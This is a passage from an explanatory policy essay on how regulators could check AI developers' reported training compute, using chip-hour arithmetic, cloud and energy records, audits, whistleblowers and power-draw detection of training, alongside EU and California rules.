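100,000 × (1,979 × 10^12) × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

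If the chip count, dates and utilization are right, a report that claims more compute than they imply is wrong. Utilization is the least certain of the three, so it helps to calculate the utilization each claim would require.

| Compute claimed for the run | Share of 8-bit peak required | What a regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.5% | Possible, if the chips also did other work or stood idle |
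| 3.4 × 10^26 | 22% | Possible, and about as efficient as DeepSeek-V3's training |
| 5.4 × 10^26 | 35% | Possible, but unusually efficient |
| 9.2 × 10^26 | 60% | Very unlikely without detailed evidence |
| More than 1.5 × 10^27 | Over 100% | Impossible with these chips in this time |

The 35% is generous, since it equals 70% of the 16-bit peak. If a developer claimed 9 × 10^26 FLOP, it probably left a second cluster off its hardware list, and its figure for the run could then be correct.

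The calculation is much less useful for checking a low figure. A developer that reports 10^26 FLOP may have trained for only part of the 90 days, used most of the chips to serve customers, or left many of them idle while engineers fixed the network. Someone who knows only the chip count can't tell these explanations from an undercount.

The same arithmetic helps with undeclared runs. To perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a company needs about 6,500 H100s if they run at their full 8-bit peak, and about 18,600 if they run at 35% of it. A regulator that knows how many chips a company has can therefore rule out an undeclared run of that size in one quarter if the company has fewer than 6,500.

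### Sellers' and cloud companies' records

Chip sellers know how many chips they delivered and to whom. If a seller delivered 150,000 chips to a company that reports owning 100,000, the company needs to account for the other 50,000. Some may be in a warehouse, or the company may have sold them. Delivery records can therefore show that a hardware list is incomplete, but not how the chips were used after delivery. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring sellers to disclose large transactions. Outsiders could learn much more from these disclosures than they can from sales totals.

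Cloud companies know more, because they bill for chip-hours and monitor performance. Erben and colleagues describe two uses for these records. The first is to identify the type of work. A customer that rented tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months probably did a large training run. The second is to estimate the run's size, by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the hours rented and an assumed utilization. This is an upper bound, since the customer may have used some of those hours for something else. A bill for 50 million H100-hours would disprove a claim that the run used 200 million from that provider, but it couldn't confirm a claim that the run used 40 million.

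The method works best for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all of their computing. It adds little for Google, because the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. If a developer rents from several cloud companies, the regulator would need records from all of them.

Erben and colleagues discuss "know your customer" rules as a way to find undeclared runs. Cloud companies would have to identify anyone with access to more than a set amount of computing power, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, included a basic version of this rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. A regulator could also keep a map of known clusters and their owners, and question those companies first.

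These ideas remain proposals in Europe, mostly for legal reasons. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand cloud companies' data. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as evidence. An honest developer would have good reason to do so if the alternative were a long investigation.

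### Electricity and images

Electricity use can show whether the chips were busy, which chip counts and rental bills don't reveal. With the usual allowance for servers and networking, 100,000 H100s need about 122 MW of IT power. At full power for 90 days, they would use about 263 gigawatt-hours. If the computing equipment used 200 gigawatt-hours in that time, it would be hard to believe a developer who explained a low compute figure by saying that most of the chips had stood idle.

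A monthly energy total can't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers, because both take a lot of power. Erben and colleagues propose using energy data to estimate a run's chip-hours independently, but note that the data would have to be detailed enough. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, so the Commission can ask for a figure, but that figure too comes from the developer. A utility's meter readings would be better evidence, though they cover everything at the site.

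Researchers, if not regulators, already use satellite images. The images can refute a claim that a site is finished or that it doesn't exist, and the visible cooling equipment limits how many chips it could hold. Baker and colleagues class images and other public information as supplements to more robust checks. That seems right for declared training runs, since images can't show a run, but for undeclared runs they may be the only evidence that a site exists.

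### Logs, auditors and employees

An auditor inside the company can see what no outside record contains, such as which job ran on which chips and what it was for. With access to the logs, they could find a run the company had omitted, a practice attempt in the wrong category, or a start date that didn't match the bills.

Erben and colleagues write that a complete record of each chip would be unwieldy, because with 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. They suggest letting developers submit the average number of chips in use, the utilization and the total running time instead. An auditor could then compare these summaries with the full logs for a few randomly chosen days. Even the full logs wouldn't show how much of a chip each job used when two jobs shared it, because current tools can't measure this.

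A company also can't prove from its logs alone that they are complete. The proposed solution is compute accounting, in which the company adds up all the verified uses of its chips and compares the total with the amount of computing the chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a developer could use this to prove that it hadn't done something, such as train a model above a threshold.

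The 100,000 H100s in the example provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. Suppose an auditor confirms that 120 million went into the declared run, 60 million into serving customers, 20 million into experiments and 10 million into idle time. That leaves 6 million unexplained. Even at full 8-bit peak, 6 million H100-hours produce only 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little for a run above a legal threshold of 10^26. At 35% of peak they produce 1.5 × 10^25, which is still enough for a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

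Declared compute may differ from the compute that chips performed for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated calculations to save memory. The Commission's counting rules exclude repeated calculations, so the declaration would be correct. Comparing chip-hours instead avoids this particular problem, because they include the time spent on repeated calculations.

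To check a company's description of a training job, an auditor could rerun part of it. Developers save copies of the weights during training. If the description is accurate, training from one copy with the same data and code should produce weights very close to the next copy. Baker and colleagues point out that this would probably need a separate cluster that both sides trust, and tests to detect code or data that don't represent the real job. Compute accounting and partial reruns are both still proposals.

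Employees can report a problem without any of this equipment. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a run and how loyal they are to the company. A large training run takes many people, so there are more potential whistleblowers. In the EU, the AI Act already extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether AI developers' staff need further protection.

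### Measurements from the hardware

The most intrusive checks measure the chips while they run. They rely on a regular cycle in training, in which all the chips calculate at full power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Inference has no such cycle because requests arrive at random.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software used only the power draw to distinguish training from inference and from other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

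Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach that fits a reporting system better. The software learned only what permitted, declared work looks like and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained undeclared training and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The approach depends on an honest recording of the declared work at the start.

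One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good rate for one chip, but a regulator monitoring 100,000 chips separately at that rate would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single meter for a whole building is more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested that idea. Its method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

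A 1% rate still means about three false alarms a day at a site with no training run, so a single alarm would be weak evidence. But a run lasting weeks would set off the alarm in almost every recording, and a regulator could wait for that pattern before asking questions.

The building-level result comes from simulated power data, and other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm. Reinforcement learning adds uncertainty because it alternates between inference and training, which the simulation treated as separate workloads. Detecting a run also does not show how large it was. Meter readings could be evidence against a company's report that it did no training at a site, but the regulator would still need chip-hours to check a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

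Two other methods would record chip activity more directly. Chips could keep secure logs of what they do, or devices on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around both systems until researchers solve several technical problems. No known reporting law includes any of these measurements.

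### What current and proposed rules provide

The EU has the most advanced written rules for checking reports, because the Commission can already compare a developer's two estimates. California's SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit.

According to Lifland and colleagues, independent verification of the monthly reports under SB 27 would start only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap on research computing. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the reports itself. If the largest training runs keep growing 5x a year, they will become about 11 times as large over those 18 months. Lifland and colleagues call the bill's verification and enforcement too weak and too slow.

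Some delay may be justified, because few organisations could do this work today and a rushed audit might be worse than none. But the bill could require developers to keep their logs from the first month, so that the first auditors could check earlier reports too. Companies would then have a reason to be careful from the start.

The penalties would give companies some reason to take the audits seriously. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, although the bill leaves the percentage blank. Only the Attorney General could enforce the penalties.

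On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended broader checks, including independent testing and verification through every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and SB 27 put these recommendations into law and in places go further. AB 1 would place evaluators inside companies, where they would be well positioned to examine compute logs if their duties included it.

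*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from the same month, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies the power to verify what they say. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for assessing AI, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also argues that a robust set of organisations able to verify claims would help policymakers make better decisions later. That advice applies to compute as much as to safety, but checking compute takes different skills. Someone who is good at testing whether a model can help make a weapon may have no experience of reconciling chip-hours with electricity bills.

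The federal FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would cover safety frameworks. At least one large developer, OpenAI, supports independent reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

### Secrets and independence

The main objection to these checks is that an auditor who can verify a report can also see the information competitors most want. Erben and colleagues expect cloud companies to resist anything that might expose their clients' information, and warn that very intrusive checks could seem heavy-handed. Baker and colleagues favour verification, but say that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever does the verifying.

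Heim and Koessler reply that cloud companies can verify compute without revealing such details. This holds for the hardware method, which needs only chips, hours and utilization. Their argument is weaker for comparing the two methods, because the second needs the model's size and the amount of training data. As a compromise, the auditor could see the figures for both methods and tell the regulator only whether the results agree. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a technical version, in which secure hardware would issue receipts proving that a job met a rule without revealing the job's contents. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would exempt small companies and most academic work.

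The other objection is about the auditors. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. An obvious one is that an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to keep the client happy. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a fee. Focal News notes that SB 27's sponsors haven't settled the cost of independent evaluation, so this is a good time to decide who pays.

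The pool of experts is also small, and people change jobs within it. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53's risk summaries, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an auditor might well be checking the work of a former colleague or a future employer. Waiting periods between jobs would help, but they would make the pool even smaller. For compute in particular, a regulator could also recruit from outside AI, since accountants and power engineers already know how to reconcile records like these.

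### Public estimates as an outside check

Public estimates would still be useful after reporting became mandatory because they rely on different evidence. Suppose a company reported 100,000 H100s at a site, implying about 122 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI had estimated 250 MW from the cooling equipment. A twofold gap is well outside Epoch's usual error. Half the building might be empty, or Epoch might have misidentified the cooling equipment, as it did in Wisconsin. A regulator couldn't tell from the gap alone which figure was wrong, but could use it to decide which site to visit first.

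Benchmark scores offer a similar check on training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This method would flag efficient developers, such as DeepSeek, along with those that had undercounted their compute. It also can't check models that nobody outside the company has tested, which are most likely to be missing from the public record.

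Reports would also improve the public estimates. If a regulator published even old figures for a few dozen sites, researchers could measure their errors against those figures instead of relying on a handful of known cases. They could then use the corrected methods on sites that no reporting law covers, such as Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia.

Checking reports against outside estimates works only if the estimates stay independent of the reports. Epoch adopts developers' published figures, which makes sense while the aim is to have the best available number. Once companies file reports regularly, though, a database built that way would agree with the reports automatically. Researchers would need to keep making their own estimate of each run and site, preferably before seeing the company's figure, and record both.
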